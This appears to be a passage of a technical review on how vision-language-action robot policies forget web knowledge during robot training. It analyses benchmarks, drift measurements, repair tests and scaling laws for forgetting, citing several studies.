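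The backbone in the row for standard image-text data answers questions about photographs nearly as well as PaliGemma2-Mix on GQA, so it can evidently interpret images. Yet its MME-P score of 88 is less than half that of the robot-only model, and a model giving proper yes-or-no answers should not score so low unless it is systematically wrong. When Lin and colleagues added descriptions of robot movements to its training data, MME-P rose to 978 while GQA stayed at 57.58. A change in the form of the replies explains this pattern better than a sudden improvement in image understanding, though confirming this would require the raw replies.

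Practice in writing text is also not enough to preserve vision-language skills. The model trained with descriptions of human videos learned to write sentences about what hands were doing, but it scores almost nothing on GQA and SEED. Co-training seems to protect the kinds of answers that the text data exercises, which is a reason to include several answer formats in any forgetting curve and to check which of them the web data contains.

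The study varied the type of text data and held the robot-only baseline's dataset fixed, but training length probably varied as well. The recipe for standard image-text data that did best in robot tests began with 200,000 steps on that data alone. A second phase of equal length mixed nine robot samples with each image-text sample and multiplied the text loss by 0.02. If the benchmarked backbone came from this recipe, it had twice as many updates as the robot-only model. Its score at the end of the first phase, before any training on robot data, would be the right starting point for its forgetting curve. Without that score, it is unclear whether the second phase maintained the GQA score of 57.69 or lowered it to that level.

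### Forgetting robot tasks is a different loss

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* measures how much a policy forgets earlier robot tasks as it learns ten LIBERO tasks one after another. It does not test whether the policy can answer questions about images, so the resistance in its title does not contradict the loss of vision-language skills described here.

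The resistance also depends on replay, which means saving some samples from each old task and mixing them into later training. The table shows the average drop in success on earlier tasks in LIBERO-Object, the suite in which the robot puts different groceries in a basket. A drop of 0.70 means 70 percentage points.

| Saved samples per old task | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small policy trained from scratch |
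|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | |
| 10 (0.2% of the task's data) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 100 (2%) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 (20%) | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Without replay, the large pretrained policies forget severely. With 100 saved samples per task, they forget very little, while the small policy still forgets a lot. In every run with replay, half of each training batch came from old tasks. π0 and GR00T N1.5 also trained for 10,000 steps per task regardless of pool size, so the improvement down their columns among runs with replay comes from a larger pool of saved samples at the same share. (The small policy trained for 50 epochs per task.) If web data behaves similarly, a fixed share of web data could prevent far less forgetting when drawn from a tiny pool than from a large one, but this experiment included no web data and did not test this.

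GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA VLA, shows that a policy can forget robot tasks without losing web knowledge. Only its action module learned, while its vision encoder and language model stayed frozen, so the backbone could not have forgotten anything about the web. Without replay, the policy's success on old tasks still dropped by 75 points. The Toyota robot-only policy, in contrast, could no longer answer questions but performed familiar tasks about as well as the co-trained policies did, with no statistically significant difference. A low score for forgetting robot tasks is therefore not evidence that web knowledge survived.

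In π0, whose vision encoder and language model did change, most of the forgetting came from the backbone. Combining the backbone from after training on a new task with the action module from before it reduced success on the old task more than the reverse pairing did.

The study then retrained the changed policy on the old task with that task's full data. π0 regained its earlier peak success in 6 to 11% of the steps it had first needed, depending on the suite, while the small policy needed 33 to 187%. This looks like strong evidence that π0 had kept most of what it seemed to have lost. However, part of the speed may come from π0 having trained on more LIBERO tasks by then than when it first learned this one, which might help with any similar task. Timing the same checkpoint on a LIBERO task it had never seen would show how much of the saving comes from retained skill on the old task.

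The study also found a flaw in its own measure that affects curves for vision-language skills. A policy that falls from 90% success to zero loses 90 points, while one that falls from 40% to zero loses only 40, though both have forgotten everything. Dividing the loss by the starting score corrects this. On benchmarks where guessing can earn points, the chance score should first be subtracted from both the starting and final scores. PaliGemma2-PT's SEED score starts at chance, so it cannot show a loss of knowledge.

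### A test for lost answer format

If a model recovers after retraining, its knowledge may have survived robot training, or the retraining may have supplied it. Researchers can distinguish the two by retraining the model on how to answer, using questions that contain none of the knowledge under test.

The first part needs no training. For each yes-or-no question, the experimenter compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply and ignores every other token, however probable. A model biased toward "no" could still fail this comparison, so a better test ranks all the questions by the probability of "yes" relative to "no" and checks whether those whose correct answer is "yes" come first. If they do, the model still has the knowledge, and it reaches the output. The same method works for multiple-choice questions, with the option letters in place of "yes" and "no".

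Failure here is less conclusive, because the output layer may be misreading features that have moved. The next step is a small repair that freezes the checkpoint, inserts a linear map between its last layer and its output layer, and trains only the map, using a few hundred yes-or-no questions about color and number. The repaired model is then tested on traffic signs or animals, which those questions don't cover. The map can only rearrange what the last layer already contains, so it can't teach the model to recognize a yield sign. If the original accuracy was 89%, the outcomes might look like this.

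| What robot training did | Free replies | "Yes" against "no" | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the probability of action tokens | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Moved the features away from what the output layer reads | 0% | 50% | 85% |
| Removed the answer from the last layer | 0% | 50% | 56% |

The original VLM should get the same repair, which matters most for a model like PaliGemma2-PT that never learned the format. The experimenter should also run the repaired checkpoint with the wrong photographs, to find out how many questions it can get right from the wording alone. If that floor is 55%, the share of the skill that survived is

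$$\frac{A_{\text{repaired}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{floor}}},$$

where $A_{\text{original}}$ is the original VLM's accuracy after its own repair. If that is still 89%, the second case in the table gives 30/34, or 88%, and the third gives 1/34, or 3%.

If the model still scores poorly after the repair, earlier layers may still hold the information, as they did for depth in MolmoAct2. Retrained probes at those layers can test this. So can a second repair that makes small low-rank additions to all layers, but it has more capacity to teach the model new answers, so its learning curve matters. If ten or thirty steps of practice on colors also bring back traffic signs and animals, the problem was probably the format. If only the practiced questions improve, the model is relearning them.

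Comparing "yes" with "no" takes no more compute than an ordinary benchmark and can be done at every checkpoint. The repair is needed at only a few checkpoints, such as steps 0, 3,000, 50,000 and 100,000 of the invented run. If free replies collapse by step 3,000 in both the 3,000-hour and the 20,000-hour run, the ordinary scores of both runs will be zero from then on and can't show any effect of data volume. The repaired scores can still differ at step 100,000, and a difference larger than the spread between seeds would be evidence that the amount of robot data affects how much web knowledge the backbone keeps.

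## Deciding whether the drift harms the robot policy

A backbone can lose web knowledge without making the robot worse at familiar tasks, as happened with the Toyota Research Institute's robot-only policy. Drift is harmful if the same training with less drift would have produced a better policy. A single run can't show that, so the evidence has to come from comparing checkpoints and runs, and from limiting drift on purpose.

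### Robot tests to run beside the drift measurements

Every checkpoint in the drift curve also needs robot tests. In-distribution (ID) tests use the tasks and scenes of the training data, and success on them shows whether the policy is learning control. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests change the objects, scenes or instructions. Each kind of change should have its own score, because a new tablecloth and a new object position make different demands on the backbone.

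Testing instruction following requires a scene with several possible targets, where only the instruction changes between trials. Dalal and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up a green mug in a scene that also held a pink one. When they asked for the pink mug, the arm still reached for the green one 90% of the time. Smaller changes to the wording are a harder test, and Shi and colleagues found that policies often failed to respond to them, even when the policies attended to the right parts of the image.

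Tracking only the gap between ID and OOD success can mislead, because the gap can narrow while the policy gets worse at both. For example, if ID success falls from 60% to 40% and OOD success from 40% to 35%, the gap narrows from 20 points to 5.

Within one run, drift, skill and overfitting all change with the training step, so almost any two curves can look related. Comparing several runs at the same step avoids this. An experimenter can fit

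$$S_{r,t} = \alpha_t + \beta D_{r,t} + \varepsilon_{r,t},$$

where $S_{r,t}$ is the OOD success of run $r$ at step $t$, $D_{r,t}$ is its drift, $\alpha_t$ is the average level at that step and $\varepsilon_{r,t}$ is noise. A negative $\beta$ means that runs that had drifted further by the same step did worse. The runs should share the same robot data and web-data share. Across data volumes, extra recordings can raise both drift and OOD success, and $\beta$ would then be positive even if the drift itself did damage.

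The relation may also differ between parts of the model. *When Adaptation Hurts* (2026), a study of the medical imaging model MedSAM, found that greater similarity to the original decoder was associated with better results on images far from the training data, while greater similarity to the original encoder was weakly associated with worse results. In *Beyond Encoder Accumulation* (2026), which examines a VLM with five vision encoders, correct answers were associated with slightly less drift in two encoders and more drift in others. Neither model controls a robot, but both results are a reason to estimate $\beta$ separately for the vision encoder and for groups of language-model layers.

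### A correlation over six checkpoints

*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, which tracked instruction retrieval in π0, provides the clearest published evidence that the drift harms the policy. It also measured out-of-distribution (OOD) success at six π0 checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 30,000, on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with changes such as reworded instructions and moved objects. OOD success rose and fell with the retrieval score (Spearman correlation 0.943). In-distribution success kept rising, so someone watching only that measure would have trained past the checkpoint with the best OOD success.

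The number sounds more decisive than it is. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of checkpoint $i$. With $n = 6$, a single swap of neighbors gives $\sum d_i^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/210 = 0.943$. The two rankings are therefore identical except for one such swap.

Both curves have a single peak, and two unrelated single-peaked curves would match this well one time in eight if the 32 possible single-peaked orders are equally likely. Counting all 720 possible orders, 6 of which match a given ranking this well, gives a chance of 1 in 120, but that treats the checkpoints as unrelated when each one continues from the last. Anything else that peaks in the middle of training, such as accuracy on held-out actions, could correlate with OOD success just as strongly. Repeating the measurement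 with a few more seeds would be far more informative than adding checkpoints to the same run.

The paper also compares individual trials of the step-30,000 policy. Features matched the instruction better in successful trials than in failed ones. Training time can't explain this result because the weights are the same in every trial. Task difficulty could explain it if harder tasks lead to both worse-matched features and more failures. The failure itself could also change the features, since a robot that has dropped its object sees unusual images. Comparing only the opening frames of trials of the same task would rule out both explanations.

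### Limiting the drift on purpose

*Semantic Anchoring* then changes the features directly. During fine-tuning, an added module averages the features at the action positions in layer 10 and splits the result into two parts. A contrastive loss pulls one part toward a text encoder's vector for the correct instruction and away from the vectors for other tasks. The other part can hold details of the movement. The module is removed after fine-tuning, so the deployed policy has the same architecture as before.

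| Policy and test | Success without the loss | Success with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| π0, LIBERO-PRO | 36.0% | 40.5% |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 36.1% | 43.8% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 43.1% | 50.3% |
| GR00T N1.6, SimplerEnv | 59.7% | 65.3% |
| π0, real robot, familiar conditions | 51.3% | 70.0% |
| π0, real robot, changed conditions | 49.5% | 71.0% |

SimplerEnv takes policies trained on real recordings and tests them in simulated copies of the real scenes. SpatialVLA is another VLA. The two versions in each row used the same robot data and training recipe, and neither used web data, so the added loss probably caused the gains. This comparison is stronger evidence than the correlation.

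This is only indirect evidence about backbone drift, though, because it tests the loss. GR00T N1.6 gained 5.6 points even though its VLM was frozen and couldn't drift. About four fifths of that gain came from one task, stacking cubes, where success rose from 5.6% to 23.6%. The text encoder also comes from a separate model trained on videos of hands handling objects, so the loss may have added structure that π0's original VLM never had. On the real robot, the tests under changed conditions all used fruit pick-and-place. Success rose by 21.5 points in those tests and by 17.5 points on the ordinary version of the task, so better control in general could explain most of the improvement under changed conditions.

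Dalal and colleagues limited backbone drift directly by penalizing the backbone's distance from a frozen copy of the VLM, as described earlier. All the policies below share the same design and the same small VLM, which has half a billion parameters.

| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone frozen | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| With the drift penalty | 68.1% | |
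| With the drift penalty and language-action alignment | 71.9% | 90.3% |

LIBERO-Plus varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and layout. On LIBERO-PRO, letting the backbone change added 17.9 points, and penalizing its drift added another 7.1. Most of the benefit came from allowing drift, but some of the drift in ordinary fine-tuning evidently harmed the policy.

Another way of protecting the VLM, co-training it while blocking gradients from the action expert, did not help here. Dalal and colleagues rebuilt this recipe from Driess and colleagues, and it scored 48.5% on LIBERO-PRO. These results come from task fine-tuning on small datasets, and the best balance may differ in robot pretraining on thousands of hours of data.

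### Evidence that robot training improves the backbone

If drift were mainly harmful, training a VLM on robot data would make it a worse starting point for new robot tasks. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, using the VLM Qwen3-VL-4B. They pretrained it on robot recordings for 100,000 steps, then trained every version the same way on 24 simulated humanoid tasks from RoboCasa. Some versions used LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights.

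| Starting point | RoboCasa success |
|---|---|
| Random weights | 20.3% |
| Original VLM | 49.5% |
| Robot pretraining, all weights | 52.0% |
| Robot pretraining with image-text questions, all weights | 53.2% |
| Robot pretraining, LoRA | 54.0% |
| Robot pretraining with image-text questions, LoRA | 52.4% |
| Image-text questions first, then robot pretraining, both LoRA | 55.2% |

Starting from random weights lowered scores by 21.6 to 29.2 points across three benchmarks and two kinds of action module, so the inherited features clearly matter. Full-weight robot pretraining still improved on the original VLM, which means its changes did more good than harm for these tasks. The experiment compares robot pretraining with none at one training length, and doesn't test whether the benefit grows or reverses with more data.

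LoRA's advantage over full updates is only 2 points in robot pretraining. Each score comes from 3,600 trials, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, not counting variation between training runs. The advantage is clearer when the model trains on image-text questions. Training on questions about object locations lowered RoboCasa success to 45.0% with full updates but raised it to 50.4% with LoRA.

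Lin, Huang and colleagues attribute this to LoRA preserving more of the original features, but they didn't measure feature drift. They also used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning in the question-answering comparison. LoRA usually uses a higher rate, so full fine-tuning might have done better at a lower one.

The paper's most informative test scales a finished LoRA update before adding it to the original weights, which varies the size of the change but not its direction. Success on LIBERO's long tasks was 92.4% without the update, 94.6% at half its trained size, 95.6% at full size, 95.0% at 1.5 times and 92.7% at double. Moderate change helped, but doubling the update removed nearly all the benefit. This update came from training on image-text questions, but the same test would work on a robot-pretrained backbone.

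The vision encoder in particular seems to need to change. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converted nine VLMs into policies with nearly identical action modules. Freezing PaliGemma's vision encoder cut SimplerEnv success from 55.3% to 13.3%, slightly below the 14.5% of a policy trained from random weights. The difference between photographs and simulated images could have caused the drop, so the researchers ran another test using only real robot images. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B to predict actions from these images, then froze its vision encoder and trained a policy on top.

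| What changed before policy training | SimplerEnv success with a frozen encoder |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.6% |
| Language model only | 28.0% |
| Language model and vision encoder | 45.7% |

Learning actions made the vision features more useful for control, even though the images were real. CKA would count this change as drift.

One way to recognize such drift is to check whether the features are becoming organized by movement. Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, score how often recorded episodes with similar image and text features also have similar arm movements. Across 12 VLAs, the score correlated with SimplerEnv success at 0.717 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.91). In two policies that differed only in whether the vision encoder was frozen, freezing lowered the score by 41% and success by 40%. The 12 VLAs differ in many respects, so the correlation doesn't show that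 raising the score would raise success. The score is still a useful addition to a CKA curve because it can show whether the features are becoming more or less organized by movement as they drift.

### Looking up actions with the backbone's features

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, tested the backbone's image features without an action module. They stored about 137,000 frames from LIBERO demonstrations, each with the actions that followed it. At run time, the robot compares image features to find the eight frames most similar to its current view from demonstrations of the requested task, then executes a weighted average of their actions. If this works, frames with similar features require similar movements.

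| VLA | LIBERO: lookup before fine-tuning | LIBERO: lookup after | LIBERO: full policy | LIBERO-Plus: lookup before | LIBERO-Plus: lookup after | LIBERO-Plus: full policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 78.6% | 91.4% | 97.5% | 52.6% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| π0.5 | 85.4% | 81.8% | 97.7% | 60.5% | 65.7% | 85.5% |
| π0-FAST | 86.6% | 95.0% | 90.6% | 58.3% | 74.0% | 25.7% |
| π0 | 86.9% | 17.9% | 71.9% | 56.7% | 2.4% | 42.9% |

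Fine-tuning on LIBERO improved lookup for five of the eight VLAs whose backbones changed, and for seven of the eight on LIBERO-Plus. The clearest exception was π0, whose image features collapsed into one cluster per task, so the frames matched as similar still came from the right task but often from the wrong moment.

The full π0 policy still succeeded in 71.9% of trials. Its action expert can use other layers and the robot's joint readings, whereas the lookup used image features from only one layer. A failed lookup is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that the policy is broken. This public π0 checkpoint may also be unusually poor, since the π0 baseline in *Semantic Anchoring* reached 88.5% on LIBERO.

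π0-FAST had the opposite problem. Lookup with its fine-tuned features succeeded in 74.0% of LIBERO-Plus trials, but the full policy managed only 25.7%. The backbone still provided useful features for the changed scenes, so its drift is unlikely to be the main reason for the failure.

Lookup barely tests whether web knowledge survives. Grachev and colleagues supply the correct task in advance, so lookup can work without interpreting the instruction. A small image classifier used in place of the VLM reached 88.7% on LIBERO and 75.5% on LIBERO-Plus. The changes in LIBERO-Plus also leave most of the required movements the same. A backbone could therefore become excellent for lookup while losing web knowledge, such as what a yield sign is.

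### Why VLM benchmarks are a poor guide to harm

Zhang and colleagues compared their nine VLMs' general benchmark scores before robot training with the success of the resulting policies. The correlation was 0.839 on Calvin, a simulated benchmark with changed scene colors, but −0.358 on SimplerEnv and −0.194 on LIBERO's long tasks. KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine, did best on SimplerEnv. With only nine models, the 95% interval for the SimplerEnv correlation runs from about −0.83 to 0.40, so the result doesn't show that better VLMs make worse policies. The benchmark scores are also approximate, because some models had results on different tests.

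A correlation across different VLMs doesn't show how robot success changes when one VLM loses some of its ability. In experiments by Lin, Huang and colleagues, updating all of Qwen3-VL-4B's weights on image-text questions lowered its scores on two general benchmarks by about 18 points on average, and average robot success fell by 2.6 to 3.6 points. Training with LoRA instead left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged and raised robot success by 1.2 to 1.8 points. A falling benchmark score within one model family is therefore worth investigating, though the large drop here came with only a small loss in robot success.

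### A decision table

In the table, ID success is rising unless otherwise noted. "Falls" means that a value drops from an earlier checkpoint by more than the spread between seeds. The probes should be retrained and, where possible, should measure skills that the OOD tests require.

| Drift | Probes | VLM benchmarks | OOD success | Most likely explanation and next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Steady | Steady | Rises | The backbone is adapting usefully. Continue training. |
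| Large | Steady | Collapse | Steady or rises | The model has probably lost the answer format. Run the repair test if the robot also has to answer questions. |
| Large | Fall | Fall | Falls | The drift is probably harmful. Repeat the run with a drift penalty. |
| Large | Fall | Fall | Steady | The OOD tests may not need the lost skill. Add one that does, such as placing an object beside a named sign. |
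| Small or large | Steady | Steady | Falls | The policy isn't using information that the backbone still has. Test instruction following and the action expert. |
| Small | Fall | Steady or fall | Falls | CKA has missed the loss of a small but important feature. Repeat the run with a drift penalty. |
| Small | Steady | Steady | Low, with low ID success | The backbone has adapted too little. Let the vision encoder train. |

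A repeated run should start from the last checkpoint before OOD success fell and use the same robot data, number of steps and web-data share. If OOD success recovers and ID success holds, the drift was harming the policy. If both fall, the penalty is blocking changes that the policy needs, and a weaker one is worth trying.

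## Predicting forgetting from data volume with a scaling law

It is expensive to train a policy on 20,000 hours of robot data just to find out how much its backbone will forget. Hancock and colleagues note that finding a good ratio of robot to web data already takes numerous training runs and real-world evaluations. A scaling law could replace some of these runs and evaluations. Researchers fit this kind of formula to small runs, then use it to predict a quantity, usually a loss, at a larger scale. No such law is known for forgetting in VLAs, but there is one for forgetting in language models that takes data volume, model size and the share of old data as inputs.

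### The forgetting law for language models

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measure forgetting as the rise in a model's loss on its pretraining data. They found that this formula predicts the loss after fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}} = \mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

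Here $\mathcal{L}^0_{\text{pt}}$ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of unique tokens in the fine-tuning set, and $N$ is the number of parameters. The share of pretraining data in the fine-tuning mixture is $p$, which corresponds to the web-data share in a robot run. The other five symbols are positive constants that differ by fine-tuning domain. Since $1+Bp$ multiplies $N$, adding pretraining data has the same effect in the formula as using a larger model. With $B = 544$, the value for arXiv papers, a 1% share is equivalent to making the model 6.4 times larger.

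The experiment used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, each pretrained on roughly 100 tokens of web text per parameter. The researchers fine-tuned them on 12 domains from The Pile, a public text collection, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens and $p$ values of 0, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. That makes 125 runs per domain and 1,500 in total. Each run lasted 12,000 steps at a constant learning rate. The fits use the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss on the new domain, just before overfitting sets in.

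The formula's mean relative error, averaged over the domains, was 0.49%, compared with at least 0.82% for an additive formula. Bethune and colleagues also fitted the law to models of up to 334 million parameters and datasets of up to 3 million tokens, then predicted the results for the two larger models on 9 and 30 million tokens with an error of 0.83%.

Their main practical finding is that $p$ = 1% largely prevents forgetting and has little effect on the loss in the new domain. The table shows the rise in pretraining loss that the law predicts for arXiv papers. The values are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients.

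| Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Rise at $p$ = 0 | Rise at $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 3 million | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 41 million | 30 million | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1.27 billion | 3 million | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 1.27 billion | 30 million | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The constant $E$ adds 0.06 to every value. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is very low at the end of pretraining and rises when fine-tuning begins. This increase undoes some of the benefit of the final low-rate phase, and would do so even if the model trained only on pretraining data.

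The small percentage errors make the law look more precise than it is, because they are measured against the whole loss rather than its rise. If the pretraining loss is about 3, an error of 0.49% is 0.015. For the largest model at $p$ = 1%, the part of the rise that depends on data volume is only 0.012 at 30 million tokens. The fit is good evidence about small models trained without old data, but weak evidence about how forgetting grows in larger models trained with a protective share of old data, which is the case closest to co-training.

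### What the law implies for a fixed share

If $N$ and $p$ stay constant and the dataset grows $k$-fold, the data-dependent term grows by $k^{\beta}$. To keep the term constant, the share has to rise to a new value $p'$ that satisfies

$$1+Bp' = (1+Bp)\,k^{\beta/\alpha}.$$

For arXiv papers, $\alpha = 0.74$ and $\beta = 0.30$. Ten times as much data doubles the term, since $10^{0.30} \approx 2$. To offset this starting from $p$ = 1%, $1 + 544p$ must grow from 6.44 to $6.44 \times 10^{0.405} = 16.4$, so $p' = 15.4/544$, or 2.8%. A hundred times as much data requires $p'$ = 7.5%.

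Other domains give quite different answers. DM Mathematics, a set of mathematics problems, differs a lot from the pretraining data, while Wikipedia resembles it.

| Domain | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $B$ | Growth of the term with 10 times the data | Share needed with 10 times the data | Share needed with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.10 | 287 | 1.3 times | 1.7% | 2.9% |
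| arXiv papers | 0.74 | 0.30 | 544 | 2.0 times | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| DM Mathematics | 0.74 | 0.44 | 9,135 | 2.8 times | 4.0% | 15.6% |

All three rows start from 1%. The two largest shares are extrapolations, because the experiment went no higher than 5%.

Under this law, forgetting grows with data volume when $p$ is fixed, but the increase can be too small to matter. For the 1.27-billion-parameter model at $p$ = 1%, going from 3 to 30 million tokens of arXiv papers adds only 0.006 to the loss. DM Mathematics needs the steepest increase in $p$ to hold forgetting constant, but because its $B$ is large, raising $p$ from 0 to 1% already shrinks the data-dependent term 28-fold. Whether to raise $p$ therefore depends on both the term's size and how fast it grows.

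The law also assumes that the pretraining data never repeats. In a separate test with the smallest model, Bethune and colleagues limited the pool of pretraining text to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A small pool was enough when there was little fine-tuning data. With a lot of fine-tuning data, training took longer and repeated the pool many times, so the model overfitted to the pool and the pretraining loss rose. Using a fixed share of web data can fail in the same way if robot training gets longer but the web pool doesn't grow.

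*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much repetition a model can tolerate. It found, in more than 2,000 pretraining runs that mixed scarce and plentiful text, that the number of times the scarce text was repeated determined when overfitting began, whether the repetition came from a small dataset or from a large share of the mixture. The best number of repetitions rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. In the hypothetical robot run of 667,000 steps at $p$ = 10%, a pool of one million web samples would repeat 17 times. The comparison is loose, because the paper's models learned from text alone and started from random weights.

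### Other laws give different answers

The earlier *CMR Scaling Law* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the largest safe share $R$ of domain text, called the critical mixture ratio. A share is safe if the loss on general text ends no more than 0.05 above its starting value and stops rising before training ends. In the notation used here, $p = 1 - R$.

They trained four models on 20 billion tokens of mixed general and financial text. The predicted critical share of financial text was 29.8% for the model with 460 million parameters, 34.9% for 940 million, 41.4% for 1.6 billion and 47.8% for 3.1 billion. That leaves between 70% and 52% for general text, far more than 1%. For academic papers, which were more common in the pretraining data than financial text, the critical share was 36.7% at 460 million parameters.

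Much of the gap with Bethune and colleagues comes from how much forgetting counts as acceptable. Their constant $E$ is 0.05 or 0.06 in all 12 domains, so it alone would reach or exceed a tolerance of 0.05. Gu and colleagues also trained on several hundred times more tokens.

The two laws even disagree about the effect of longer training. For a given model, Gu and colleagues fit

$$R_{\text{critical}} = a\,T^{s} + b,$$

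where $T$ is the number of training tokens, and find that the critical share rises with $T$. A longer run can therefore use less general text. This happens because the general loss in their runs first rose and then fell, so a longer run gave more mixtures time to recover.

In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) describe when such a recovery is possible. The general loss can eventually fall below its starting value if the model has not finished learning from general text or if the new data resembles the old. Otherwise, more training usually makes the model worse on general text. Gu and colleagues pretrained all their models on 200 billion tokens, which is 435 tokens per parameter for the smallest but only 65 for the largest. The larger models may therefore have tolerated more financial text partly because they still had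 more to learn from the general text. Gu and colleagues fit the law separately for each model size, so it can't predict the critical share for a larger model.

Wang, Tissue and colleagues also fitted a law that includes the share of old data, $p$. In one fit, the loss on general text shifts in proportion to $1 - e^{-3.24(1-p)}$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 1% reduces this shift by about 0.1%, and even $p$ = 50% reduces it by only 17%. In Bethune and colleagues' law for arXiv papers, the first 1% removes 75% of the data-dependent term. The exponential can't represent such a steep benefit from the first 1%, so the small benefit it predicts may reflect the choice of formula. But Wang, Tissue and colleagues also trained on far more new text than Bethune and colleagues did, and a small share of old data may protect less in long training. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*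 (2026) also reports that adding old data alone had little effect on the trade-off between learning and retention in a one-billion-parameter model.

Later studies disagree on whether the best ratio at small scale remains best at larger scale. Sedova and colleagues trained models on 50 million tokens of German and unlimited English. They found that the German share needed to reach the best number of repetitions fell from 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters to 1.9% for one with 539 million. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), which assumes no source ever runs out, reports that mixtures chosen in small runs also work for much larger models and training budgets. That assumption probably explains much of the difference. Robot developers with a small, curated pool of web data are closer to the German case.

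A law for $p$ also depends on the loss weights, so it holds only for one setting of them. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss, without changing the samples, raised accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K from 27.67% to 38.59% and slightly raised accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU.

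### Why these numbers don't carry over to robots

If a VLA followed Bethune and colleagues' law and began with $p$ = 10% at 3,000 hours, keeping the data-dependent term constant up to 20,000 hours, the range that Wu and colleagues covered, would require raising $p$ to 14% with the Wikipedia coefficients, 22% with those for arXiv papers and 31% with those for DM Mathematics. Nothing indicates which of the three, if any, robot data resembles.

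Hours of robot data are also hard to convert into text tokens. At one sample per second and 350 action tokens per sample, 3,000 hours contain 3.8 billion tokens, more than 100 times the largest dataset in Bethune and colleagues' experiment. A policy that learns by flow matching has no action tokens to count.

Fine-tuning a language model on new text keeps the same word-prediction loss and output layer. Robot training uses a different loss, and *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that the untrained action expert typically needs many steps to learn its task. In *TwinBrainVLA*, even an equal mix of robot and web data did not protect the VLM, so 1% web data is not a safe default.

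The content of the new data can matter much more than its volume. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter language model on either mathematics or Korean, using the same number of tokens. The loss on other text rose by 0.043 after mathematics and 0.657 after Korean, 15 times as much. They trace part of the damage to words that are rarely prediction targets in the new data. At every step, the loss slightly lowers these words' scores, and the Adam optimizer enlarges these small updates. A policy that learns only from action tokens is an extreme case, since ordinary words are never targets. In a flow-matching policy, the action loss bypasses the word-output layer, so this mechanism shouldn't apply, and the two kinds of policy probably need separate scaling laws.

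Bethune and colleagues mixed in text from the same collection used for pretraining, but VLM developers often don't release their data, so a robotics team has to use a substitute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that training on substitute data can increase forgetting. They fine-tuned a Llama model to write code in a hardware description language and mixed in pretraining data from a different model family. With ordinary next-word training on that data, the model forgot more than it did when fine-tuned without it. Penalizing changes to the model's original predictions on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting. Substitute data seems safer for measuring forgetting. Wang, Tissue and colleagues used a public web collection in place of Llama's unknown pretraining data, fitted their law to short runs, and closely predicted the loss in longer ones.

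The law describes the checkpoint with the best validation loss. Bethune and colleagues note that training on a larger dataset takes more steps to reach that point, so $\beta$ combines the effects of more data and longer training. Robot developers, however, usually choose the number of steps in advance.

The stopping rule may also affect how much forgetting depends on model size. Wang, Tissue and colleagues trained models with 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters at a constant learning rate and found that general loss shifted by nearly the same amount in all of them. In Bethune and colleagues' law, larger models forget much less. The results may differ because larger models overfit sooner, so choosing the best validation checkpoint gives them fewer updates.

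Marek and colleagues found that longer pretraining also made a small model of fixed size forget more, because it left the model less spare capacity for new information. They note that developers train some modern models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 100 in the forgetting law's experiment.

**Loss and drift.** Features can change a lot without changing the text loss, as in the earlier toy example. The loss also averages over many skills, so a single loss curve can hide the decline of a skill that the robot needs. *CapTrack* (2026), which tests many capabilities separately, finds that mixing in old data reduces forgetting for some and increases it for others.

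### Fitting the same form to VLA runs

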